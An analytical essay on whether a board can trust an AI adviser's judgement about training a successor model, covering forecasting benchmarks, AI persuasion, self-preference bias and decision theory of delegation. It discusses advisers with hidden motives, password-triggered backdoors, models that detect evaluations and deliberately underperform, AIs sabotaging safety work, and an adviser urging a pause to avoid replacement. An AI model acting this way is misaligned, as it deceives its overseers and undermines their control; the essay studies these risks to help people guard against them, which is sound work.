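The board can question its own AI system on the day the engineers propose the next step, while an outside evaluator needs a contract, staff and time. A system in an intermediate tier, roughly level with human experts, could help with that decision in several ways. Current systems already do some of this work well, but their record is much weaker on the questions that matter most to the board.

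### Four jobs for the adviser

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. *Risk evaluation*, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a kind of development is, is the explorers' flashlight. *Capability restraint* is their ability to stand still until the way is clear. Progress in making AI safe is a lamp that melts the slime. AI systems may also do much of the safety research, but a board taking advice mostly needs risk evaluation and capability restraint.

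Carlsmith suggests that AIs could help evaluate risk by designing and running tests, helping to write and criticise safety cases, and forecasting where a line of development will lead. He singles out forecasting because developers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, then use the scores to train and judge the system. AIs could also support restraint by showing a developer the likely consequences of a step, finding deals that suit both sides of a rivalry, and devising ways to verify promises, such as monitoring built into chips.

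For the imagined board, this amounts to four jobs:

| Job | A question the board might ask | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting risk | How likely is the new system to break out of its sandbox during training? | The adviser's record on similar questions that events have settled |
| Finding faults in a plan | What would our monitoring miss? | Each fault the adviser reports |
| Comparing options | Should we train now, wait, or improve the present system? | The reasons given, and later the result of the option chosen |
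| Helping rivals agree | What limit could our nearest rival and we both accept and verify? | Whether the rival accepts the terms and inspections work |

Finding faults requires the least trust from the directors, because engineers can try to reproduce a reported fault whatever the adviser's motives. A report of no faults is much weaker evidence. Suppose a safety plan has a 30% chance of containing a serious fault, and the adviser finds 60% of such faults. If it reports none, the chance of a fault falls only to about 15%. If it is hiding faults, the chance stays at 30%.

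Carlsmith mainly hopes for a "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to improve safety work radically but could not disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. He is unsure whether it exists or whether developers would stay in it for long. People may be unable to tell whether the AIs' safety work is any good, and AIs that seek power may sabotage that work in particular. Any system strong enough to help may also be strong enough to take over. He also worries that AIs will be able to speed up AI research well before they can give good advice about it. METR found that late-2026 models were poor at designing evaluations, which is an early sign of this.

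A reader commenting on the essay asked who does the risk evaluation, who reads it, and why they would act on it. Carlsmith replied that he had left such details out on purpose. A board has to settle them, because if the adviser's report goes first to the managers whose product is waiting for approval, the directors may never see its most important findings.

### Forecasting

The best evidence on any of the four jobs comes from forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports on a continuing competition between AI systems and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices. According to Epoch AI, scores are adjusted for difficulty and run from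 0 to 100%, and an uninformed guess earns 50%.

Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though this does not show that they were equally accurate. If the leading system, built by Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a shortfall as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect new human predictions in the autumn.

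Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs were compared with how people had performed two years earlier. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that when developers enter several systems every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck.

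A sharper criticism is that ForecastBench gives forasters the current market price on its market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. They may appear equal partly because both stayed near a price that other people had set, and the board would have no such price to start from.

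AIs have also done well in live contests. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One person built the winner in under 150 hours. But the questions covered only four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

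*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a former sceptic who now works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournament results to exhibition matches. It says AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, finds that nobody has tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or statistical noise. Even if the best AIs are slightly worse than superforecasters, they are far cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a superforecasters' report costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI service charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A board could afford to ask hundreds of small questions and score the answers.

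### Why the board's question is harder

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of forecast at which AIs are still unproven. The decision about a successor involves all of them.

The board wants a conditional forecast of what will happen if it approves the new system. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AIs still trailed superforecasters.

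It is also *causal*, because the board wants to know what its approval would cause. A correct conditional forecast can mislead here. Suppose half of all new models are sound and half have a hidden flaw. The board usually detects trouble, so it releases 90% of the sound models and 20% of the flawed ones. A released model causes a serious incident 2% of the time if it is sound and 40% if it is flawed. The correct answer to "If we release this model, how likely is an incident?" is then about 9%, because release is a sign that the board's checks went well. If the board took 9% as a reason to skip the checks and release everything, the incident rate would be 21%.

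Researchers at the institute are studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from a saved position with one decision changed. A developer could similarly train pairs of small models that differ in one respect, then score the adviser's predictions of how their behaviour will differ. Accurate predictions about small models would not guarantee accurate predictions about large ones, but they would be better evidence than a high score for forecasting share prices.

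Good forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's recent example is a forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. Some experts regard the errors as one long run of bad luck, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that the errors come from the usual method of starting from past rates of change. If they are right, the adviser will tend to underestimate how large the next step is, and errors in that direction are dangerous. According to the institute's experts, telling the AI to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the AI just raises every estimate without working out the implications.

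Finally, some of the harm might appear years later. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score their predictions over such periods.

### Shulman: trust earned on questions with answers

Carl Shulman hopes that good advisers could settle many questions that people now leave to subjective judgement, such as what another government intends or how a policy will turn out. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a claim that is 70% likely given the evidence. People it suits act as if it were certain, and their opponents act as if it were false. If everyone had an adviser whose 70% estimate they could trust, they could act on that estimate.

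He proposes to earn the trust by testing:

1. Developers write a small set of rules for good reasoning, such as fixing a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether the same argument would convince if the political sides were swapped.
2. They measure how well AIs that follow the rules answer questions with known answers, including questions about events after the AI's training data ends.
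3. They train an AI to deceive its judges while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
4. They apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check directly.

The rules must be few and simple, or somebody could write the desired conclusions into them. Shulman cites scientific publishing as a precedent. By his account, only about half the results in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Results hold up much better when a journal accepts a study before anyone knows its outcome.

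The fourth step is the weak point, since rules that work on questions with known answers may fail on the rest. Shulman would test this with very hard historical forecasts, such as whether an AI given only the data of 1900 could foresee quantum mechanics. But there is only one history, and its events are connected. An AI corrected on the recession of 2008 has also learned something about unemployment that year, so asking it about unemployment is no longer a fair test. The imagined company has the same difficulty. It could show the adviser only the records from before an earlier step and ask it to predict the result, but a company that has taken six steps has at most six such cases.

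Shulman also wants people with opposed interests to be able to check the adviser for themselves. If engineers on the left and right each trained a model for accuracy and the models gave the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs, voters would have a good reason to believe those answers. He thinks this kind of check would be fairly easy once the technology is mature and widely understood.

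Checking whether an adviser can be trusted would be hard in the early period, when its advice matters most. A model may behave well until it receives a secret password, and Shulman doubts that inspecting its code and training records would reliably reveal this. A country or company that is behind may lack the skill to check the leader's model, and the leader may refuse to hand over the source of its advantage. As a partial remedy, Shulman suggests having the weaker party's model cross-examine the stronger one, since following a proof is often easier than finding it. This would help more with technical claims than with predictions about a rival's intentions.

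### Dai: an adviser that recommends stopping

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, puts forward a narrower hope in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. Dai argues that AIs with enough skill at strategy may realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build successively better AIs, is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage it. They might then persuade people to pause AI development, or help them do it.

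Dai's main condition is that the advisers are aligned. The approach is for someone who is fairly confident that near-human-level AIs will be aligned but worried about what comes after them. If the advisers are misaligned, better strategy could help them take over. Dai previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, but now suspects that this may be too hard. High-level strategy has some of the same difficulties, since it is rarely clear afterwards who was right and developers must rely on human judges. But its aim is clearer, and AIs can build up to it from simpler planning.

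Dai wants AIs to advise people and work with them rather than refuse to do research that advances AI. Refusal would itself be a form of misalignment, because the AI would be defying its developer, and a company could probably train it away. Companies might also train away the advice. One commenter on the post fears that developers will use reinforcement learning to bias AIs against accurate estimates of the risk, and that this will work.

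Another comment points out that many strategically competent people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now, but can't coordinate the world to stop. Insight from AI advisers would therefore add little by itself, and the advisers would need more influence than these people have to make a difference. Relying on that influence makes for an uncomfortable safety plan, because a misaligned AI would also need influence over governments.

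A recommendation to pause does not prove that an adviser is honest, either. A system with a hidden objective might recommend one to prevent the training of a successor that would replace it. If an adviser recommends a pause, the directors should ask it to name specific dangers that their staff can look for, just as they would if it recommended going ahead.

### Goldhaber: rivals who trust the same reasoning

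Goldhaber begins with the difficulty Dai's commenter raises. He thinks rivals could coordinate if people trust their AI advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods to find the truth, and they share enough standards of reasoning for people and AIs to rely on one another's conclusions.

In one of his scenarios, nearly everyone in the world has such an adviser. People learn that uncontrolled AI progress would probably harm them, and they know everyone else is hearing the same, so a large majority comes out against the race at once. In the other, governments consult advisers that explain each side's position and the consequences of each move. These advisers also suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement. Fewer governments would then attack a rival's AI projects out of fear or misunderstanding.

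A shared estimate of the risk could affect whether companies keep an agreement to slow down. Suppose a company values winning the race at 100, an agreed slowdown at 60 and a catastrophe at zero. If it thinks racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a race it expects to win is worth 90, so it will break the agreement. If it thinks the risk is 50%, the race is worth 50 and it will prefer the slowdown. Advisers that convinced every company of a 50% risk would remove the temptation to cheat, provided that the estimate was true. If the risk were really 10%, honest advisers would say so and the agreement might collapse.

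Goldhaber worries that people may be unable to validate the advice, and that many groups will advertise "truthful" AI whether or not they have built it. He also worries that reliance on wise advisers could gradually remove decisions from human control, and that building trustworthy advisers may take longer than building more capable ones. In a comment on Dai's post, he expects skill at strategy to improve mostly along with general capability, but he thinks shared standards need deliberate work on auditing and institutions.

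Carlsmith is also unsure how much AI labour would help bring about a global pause if the world already has the technical means and lacks only the political will. This doubt gained some support in September 2026, when the American president refused the slowdown that leading companies had backed. An AI adviser could have drafted better terms, but it is hard to see what additional fact would have changed the president's answer.

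### Persuasion without accuracy

All three hopes depend on good advice persuading people, but the evidence suggests that a large quantity of advice also persuades them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, released the preprint in June and later added a follow-up.

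In the first experiment, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The AIs shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. In a later experiment, the AIs beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The people being persuaded were online volunteers, so the study does not show how easily an AI could persuade a panel of experts.

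The AIs' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

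Persuasion also changed behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional fundraisers achieved.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But a board that votes an hour after reading the advice would vote before the effect had time to fade.

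An adviser that becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate is therefore dangerous even if it has no bad intentions, because more directors will vote for its mistaken advice. The directors could limit its advice to one page, have staff check a random sample of its claims before the meeting, and ask a second system to argue the opposite case at the same length. The study directly supports only the limit on length and speed, and even that removes the AI's advantage over people without making its claims more accurate.

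Flattery makes the danger worse, because people are easiest to persuade when they already want to agree. Shulman observes that people prefer news that confirms their views, though nobody subscribes to a service that promises to lie. Goldhaber expects that the average user might still enjoy flattery even after developers have largely trained it out of their models. A company can test for flattery with little effort by giving two fresh copies of the adviser the same evidence, telling one that the board hopes to launch and the other that the board hopes to wait, and comparing their risk estimates.

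### A developer's model on the developer's next model

The board's adviser is in an awkward position even if it is accurate and plain-spoken, because the company that wants to sell its successor also trained it, chooses its questions and decides which answers the directors see. Goldhaber fears a bias that would play down the risk of catastrophe, but a company in the lead might also gain from advice that everyone should slow down.

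Models can favour their maker without anyone intending it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In some experiments, they either identified the model correctly or told it that it was a competitor's, then asked it to match good and bad words with company names. OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was Google's Gemini.

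The preference carried over into advice. In one case the researchers posed as a hospital that was considering a medical chatbot, and asked how safe it was. The descriptions differed in which model ran the chatbot. GPT-4o gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Rating if the chatbot ran on GPT | Rating if it ran on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT" | 4.77 | 4.61 |
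| "You are Gemini" | 4.57 | 5.12 |

When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o also rated a job candidate slightly higher if the candidate had praised GPT and dismissed Gemini than if the candidate had done the reverse. Across the advice experiments, the models significantly favoured the option connected with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. Instructing the models to be neutral made almost no difference.

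The gaps were often less than a quarter of a point, which would rarely decide a vote unless the options were close. The advice experiments used only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old by late-2026 standards. Lehr and colleagues also compared rival products and did not ask a model about its own successor. But the models favoured their own companies and names, and a successor normally shares its predecessor's company and often its name.

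The experiments also suggest a remedy. When the researchers used GPT-4o without telling it which model it was, its preference for its own name disappeared. The imagined company could remove all names from the test results before the adviser sees them, or submit the results twice with the names swapped. Either method would work less well if the adviser could recognise its own family's style, and neither would help if training had made the adviser too optimistic about every new model.

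Anthropic has already used its models to assess its own AI research. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of that research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had made the ratings.

A biased rater could lean either way, since a high figure makes Claude look capable and a low one makes self-improving AI seem far off. The rise from under 1% to 26% would be more trustworthy than either figure alone if the same model had rated every month by the same standard, because a constant bias would affect both figures. The rise is also too large to attribute to a slightly generous rater, unless the rater or the standard changed.

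The conflict would become serious if a developer tied a checkpoint to such an index. Suppose the imagined board promised to stop and review its plans once AI led half of the company's research. The ratings from its own model would then determine when the review was due. Staff could rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's scores, and a rival's model could rate the same sample. If the three sets of ratings disagreed by more than a few points, the board would have reason to hold the review early.

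## When it is reasonable to follow the adviser

After testing its adviser for bias, the board must still decide how far to follow the advice. Perfection is too high a standard, since people sensibly follow doctors who give their case less thought than they would like, and financial advisers whose fees they resent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from such cases and examines when a rational person should let an AI decide. It covers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, the range of problems it can get at and solve. The answer depends on whether the person hands over every decision or only one kind.

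Their subject is delegation, in which the AI chooses, but the results apply equally to a board that adopts every recommendation.

### Total trust

Suppose first that the board and the adviser want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. The board *totally trusts* the adviser if, on learning that the adviser's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, its own estimate becomes at least that number too. In symbols, for every quantity X and every number t:

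E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here π stands for the board's probabilities, E_π for an estimate based on them, and E(X) for the adviser's estimate of X. The vertical bar means "given that". If the directors learn that the adviser expects at least ten security incidents next year, they must expect at least ten themselves.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, proved that total trust is exactly what it takes to hand over every decision. Let S be the payoff from whatever the adviser would choose. The board totally trusts the adviser if and only if, for every set of options and every option O in it:

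E_π[S] ≥ E_π[O]

If the directors do not trust the adviser's valuations, there is always some decision they should not delegate to it. For example, suppose the adviser will value a project at either £10 million or £4 million, and the directors would expect the project to be worth only £7 million even if the adviser said £10 million. Given a choice between the project and a certain £9 million, the adviser would take the project whenever its valuation was £10 million. The directors would expect only £7 million in those cases, so they would do better to take the £9 million every time than to delegate the choice.

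A board can have total trust in an adviser without copying its opinions. *Local Trust*, an essay that builds on this work, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn that Alice is at least 75% confident of rain, your own confidence rises to 75%. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, it rises only to 70%, because you think she is a little overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her place your bets than place them yourself based on your current opinion. It would be even better to hear her forecast, adjust it and place the bets yourself, which is a good reason for a board to take advice instead of delegating outright.

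Trust can also be limited to one subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They also prove that you totally trust someone's estimate of a particular quantity if and only if you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The directors might therefore trust their adviser completely on how often a model will break into a test network, but hardly at all on whether to sell the model.

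### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to an adviser with different values. Let u be the board's values and V the adviser's. Let [ω] be the information that the adviser has the particular beliefs and values it would have in situation ω. The board should be willing to hand over every decision if and only if, for any two acts a and b and in every situation ω:

if E_π(u(a) | [ω]) > E_π(u(b) | [ω]), then E_ω(V_ω(a)) > E_ω(V_ω(b))

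In words, if the board knew exactly what the adviser believed and valued, and preferred a to b on that basis, the adviser would have to prefer a to b as well. The adviser may value everything twice as highly as the board does, since that leaves the ranking unchanged, but it may not rank any pair of acts in the opposite order. The theorem also restricts beliefs. If the adviser considers one event more likely than another, a board that learned this must not consider the first event less likely than the second.

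The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The board and the adviser each choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own beliefs and values, and there are finitely many possible situations.
- The adviser is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- Acts can be combined. If a and b are possible acts, so is "a if it rains, otherwise b".
- If the adviser is indifferent between two acts, the board can't rule out its choosing either.
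- There are two outcomes, one of which the board prefers, that some act would bring about in every situation.

The standard is so strict because of the assumption about combining acts. If the board and the adviser disagree about a and b in one situation, somebody can construct a decision whose options differ only in that situation. The board can only lose by delegating that decision, so a single disagreement rules out handing over *every* decision, even if the disagreement would rarely matter in practice.

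The theorem is less alarming than it first appears, because no company needs to delegate every conceivable choice, and few human chief executives would pass the same test. Real AI systems also do not consistently maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as a benchmark. They argue that if broad delegation is so demanding with a rational and transparent AI, it must be harder with an opaque one. That is plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

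### Handing over one kind of decision

When the board delegates only one kind of decision, the adviser merely has to do better on average. Herrmann and colleagues work this out for gambles that one can accept or reject. The expected loss from a rule D for choosing gambles is:

L(D) = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g)

The sum covers every situation ω. In each, the integral covers the losing gambles that the rule accepts and the winning ones it rejects. The amount at stake is |g(ω)|, and μ describes how likely each gamble is to come up. The board should delegate if the adviser's loss is no greater than its own. This can be true even if the board dislikes some of the adviser's choices, as long as the adviser's better information reduces the loss by more elsewhere.

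An adviser's reach, meaning the options open to it, can make delegating better than deciding for oneself, even when the adviser is no wiser. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its average payoff is not negative. Alice can choose from three boxes. Bob can choose from those and two more, neither of which can lose money. On a score of losses minus gains, where lower is better, Alice gets −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate. The board's adviser would have useful reach if it thought of a safeguard that nobody else had thought of. But reach can also make things worse. The paper gives sophisticated manipulation as an example of an option that an AI may have and people lack.

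People also seem to distinguish between taking an AI's advice and giving it wider authority. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants considered the same AI advisers for tasks that gave the advisers more autonomy. More participants opted out of using any adviser, and even those who agreed with an adviser's decisions and reasons did not always accept it in the wider role.

### One adviser, two decisions

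A hypothetical example shows how much the kind of decision matters. Half of the proposals that reach the board are unsafe. There is a 10% chance that the adviser has a hidden motive to say "proceed" whatever the evidence. Otherwise it is honest but misjudges 20% of safe proposals and 20% of unsafe ones. It therefore approves 28% of unsafe proposals (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) and objects to 18% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.2).

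In the first decision, the board chooses whether to let staff use a new office tool. Wrongly proceeding and wrongly waiting each count as a loss of 1. Following the adviser gives an average loss of 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.23, compared with 0.4 for a person who is right 60% of the time.

In the second decision, the board chooses whether to train a much stronger successor. The loss from wrongly waiting is still 1, but the loss from wrongly proceeding is 100.

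| Rule (illustrative average losses) | Office tool | Stronger successor |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the adviser | 0.23 | 14.09 |
| Follow a person who is right 60% of the time | 0.40 | 20.20 |
| Always wait | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always proceed | 0.50 | 50.00 |

The adviser is better than the person at both decisions, yet following its advice about the successor leads to losses about 28 times as large as those from always waiting. Evidence that an AI outperforms human experts is therefore not enough to decide whether to follow it, because waiting may be better than relying on either the AI or the experts.

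If e is the adviser's error rate when honest and m is the chance of a hidden motive, following it on the successor beats waiting only when:

101 × (1 − m) × e + 100 × m < 1

It is reasonable to follow the adviser only if the chance that it is honestly wrong and the chance that it has a hidden motive add up to less than about 1%. An adviser with a 0.9% chance of each would fail, because the total is about 1.8%.

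### Warnings and permission

The adviser's warnings are more informative than its permission. It objects to 72% of unsafe proposals and 18% of safe ones, so a warning is four times as likely when the proposal is unsafe. It approves 82% of safe proposals and 28% of unsafe ones, so permission is only about 2.9 times as likely when the proposal is safe. If the chance that the adviser secretly wants to proceed rose to 50%, the ratio for permission would fall to 1.5, but the ratio for warnings would still be 4, because an adviser with this motive never issues a warning. Suspecting the adviser of this motive is therefore a reason to discount its permission but not its warnings.

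The costs also give the board more reason to act on a warning than on permission. With costs of 100 and 1, the board should proceed only if the chance that the proposal is unsafe is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Suppose the company's own tests have already brought the chance down to 0.5%. Without the adviser, the board would proceed, at an average loss of 0.5. A warning would raise the chance to about 2%, which is enough to justify stopping, and proceeding unless warned would cut the average loss to 0.32. The adviser is therefore worth heeding here, although it was far too unreliable to follow when half the proposals were unsafe. In that example, permission lowered the chance of danger from 50% to about 25%, still far above the 1% that the board needs.

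In a narrow range of cases, the adviser's approval can still decide whether the board proceeds. If the tests left a 2% chance of danger and there were a 10% chance that the adviser had a hidden motive, its approval would lower the chance of danger to 0.7%, and the board could proceed. If the chance of a hidden motive were 50%, approval would lower the chance of danger only to 1.3%, and the board should wait. The board therefore needs a good estimate of the adviser's motives to rely on its approval, but can heed a warning largely without one.

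The advantage shrinks when waiting does harm, for example because a rival is about to release a comparable system without safeguards, or because hospitals urgently need the new model to defend their networks. If half the proposals are unsafe, following the adviser is better than always waiting once the loss from wrongly waiting exceeds about 34. If that loss exceeds 400, the board should proceed even after a warning. The example also assigns no loss to waiting on an unsafe proposal, but there is one if outside risk keeps growing in the meantime.

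Warnings also deserve less weight if the hidden motive favours waiting, perhaps because the system would rather not be replaced. The two ratios are then swapped. A board that obeys every warning will seldom discover which ones were false, since it never sees what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

### Conditions for following advice

A real board does not know how often the adviser is wrong, how likely it is to have a hidden motive, or how much damage a mistake would do. Six conditions help the directors estimate these quantities or reduce the danger. The directors should look for an adviser that has a record on similar questions with known outcomes, gives reasons a person can check, and has no stake in the answer. They should also look for independent advisers, a decision that can be reversed, and people who are able to refuse.

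A good record consists of answers the adviser gave to similar questions before anyone knew the outcomes. About 300 such answers without a mistake would give 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1%. Herrmann and colleagues describe learning whether to delegate by repeatedly trying both delegating and not delegating. In their preliminary simulations, this process settled on the better policy, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

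An adviser's long track record can mislead because the questions with known outcomes may be easier than the present one. The record may also reflect how the system behaves when it suspects it is being tested. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models detected evaluations and deliberately underperformed.

Independent advisers can reduce both honest error and the danger of a hidden motive. Suppose the board consults five advisers like the one in the example and trains the successor only if all five approve. If they are fully independent, the average loss falls from 14.09 to about 0.40, which is slightly better than always waiting. If they come from one developer and either all have the hidden motive or none does, the loss falls only to about 5.3, and adding more advisers would never bring it below 5.

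For evidence that its advisers are independent, the board could ask for ones from different developers, trained on different data, that answer before seeing one another's work. It could also check how often their past mistakes coincided. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the advice is right because, as AISI warns, shared data and training methods may make AI outputs more alike than human ones.

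The directors can also examine the advice itself. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and says most real evaluations do both. The directors rely mainly on the process when they trust the adviser's track record, and on the work when their engineers reproduce a fault the adviser reported. Tomašev and colleagues say that a mathematical proof is easy to verify, so it requires little trust in its author, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision. The best evidence for a recommendation is that staff can reach it from the stated reasons without the adviser's help.

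Reasons that pass every check can still support bad advice. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which models delegation to an AI that may or may not be aligned, gives a medical example. If doctors know that a heart procedure works better for patients under 40, they can reject an AI whose predictions contradict this. But a misaligned AI could make predictions consistent with that fact and still give harmful recommendations about individual patients. AISI adds that training concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

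An adviser's good reasons may also lead a board to stop investigating too soon. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses an ideal decision-maker who can pay for more evidence after hearing from an AI. Leaving aside the cost of the evidence, advice never harms the decision on average when there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, but it can when there are three. The decision-maker may find the advice decisive enough to skip evidence they would otherwise have gathered, which would have improved the final choice. A board can face three possibilities, since a proposal could be safe, dangerous in a way the monitors catch, or dangerous in a way they miss. It should therefore commission its tests before it reads the recommendation.

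The board can test whether the adviser has a stake in the answer much as it tested for flattery, by varying something that should not affect the advice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) does this for shopping by varying the user's wealth. It defines *adversarial delegation* as recommending higher prices, on average, to a rich user than to a poor one when neither has asked for this. This can be measured from inputs and outputs alone, without assuming anything about the AI's intentions. The company could likewise present the same proposal as profitable for the developer, for a rival or for nobody, and compare the advice. Such a test can mislead if the adviser recognises it or favours an interest that the testers did not think to vary.

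Mistakes do less harm when a decision can be reversed. In the example with half of the proposals unsafe, following the adviser is better than always waiting as long as wrongly proceeding does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as wrongly waiting. A week's trial with 20 employees might meet that condition when a public launch would not. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on authority for actions that people cannot undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than for those they can, such as drafting the email. The evidence that a decision is reversible should be a rehearsal in which staff withdraw the system within the time they promised.

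But a decision may be reversible only on paper. The company can switch off a model and still be unable to undo an attack the model has already carried out or recover a stolen copy. Pressure at work can also make a decision harder to reverse. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, observes that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to increase delegation step by step. It recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated and why, and says that people should be able to take work back "without friction or stigma".

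People need authority, time and knowledge to refuse a recommendation. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation for a gap in rank or ability so wide that it hinders communication and causes errors. Directors may feel such a gap with a system that has been right for years. A list of past refusals and their results would be useful evidence of whether directors can refuse in practice. The company could also include a few deliberately bad recommendations in the directors' papers to see whether anyone objects.

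A high rate of refusal is not a good sign in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the combined accuracy of a person and an AI:

accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − H) × A × R

H and A are the chances that the person and the AI are right on their own. R is how often the person accepts correct advice, and F is how often they accept incorrect advice. Suppose a director is right 60% of the time and an adviser is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the director always follows the adviser, accuracy is 80%. If the director accepts half of all conflicting advice regardless of quality, accuracy is 70%. If the director accepts 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect advice, accuracy is about 85%. Refusing advice helps only if people can tell bad advice from good, which is hardest on the questions where they most need an adviser.

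### Conditions instead of verification

Herrmann and colleagues want to focus on deciding when AI is aligned enough for a particular use, rather than on making it perfectly aligned. A bolder argument from 2026 is that verification should not be the main goal for people who want AI to judge the alignment of other AI. Scientists constantly rely on results they have not reproduced, because the scientific community can challenge poor work and hold researchers responsible. By analogy, people could delegate to an AI whose inner workings they don't fully understand if it could apply general rules sensibly to cases the rules don't settle, handle unusual cases predictably, and remain open to correction when people find mistakes.

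The argument has a practical advantage, since a company may never be able to prove that a model is aligned. It also fits the theorems, under which delegating to an imperfect adviser can be useful. But the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen draws a different conclusion from the comparison with science. She thinks trust among researchers depends on their moral responsibility to one another, which an AI cannot share. In her view, people can rely on an AI as they would on an instrument, rather than trust it, and only where the stakes are low or they can examine its output closely.

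A more direct objection is that somebody must verify the conditions too. A company can observe only that a model has been predictable and correctable in the cases tested, not that it is so in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why this gap is hard to close. Developers cannot safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as its honesty. A model with a hidden motive could accept every correction until one conflicted with that motive.

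How serious the objection is depends on the decision. For the office tool, the board can tolerate a 10% chance of a hidden motive, so ordinary evidence about the six conditions may be enough. For the successor, the board would have to show that the chance was well below 1%. It would then have to verify alignment even if it only asked under what conditions to delegate, because the absence of a hidden motive would be one of those conditions.

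## Whether one tier can vouch for the next

A company that needs such evidence about a successor will probably ask its current system to help produce it. If the board accepts the evidence, the successor will help assess the next system, so one bad judgement can affect every later one.

### The chain and its first link

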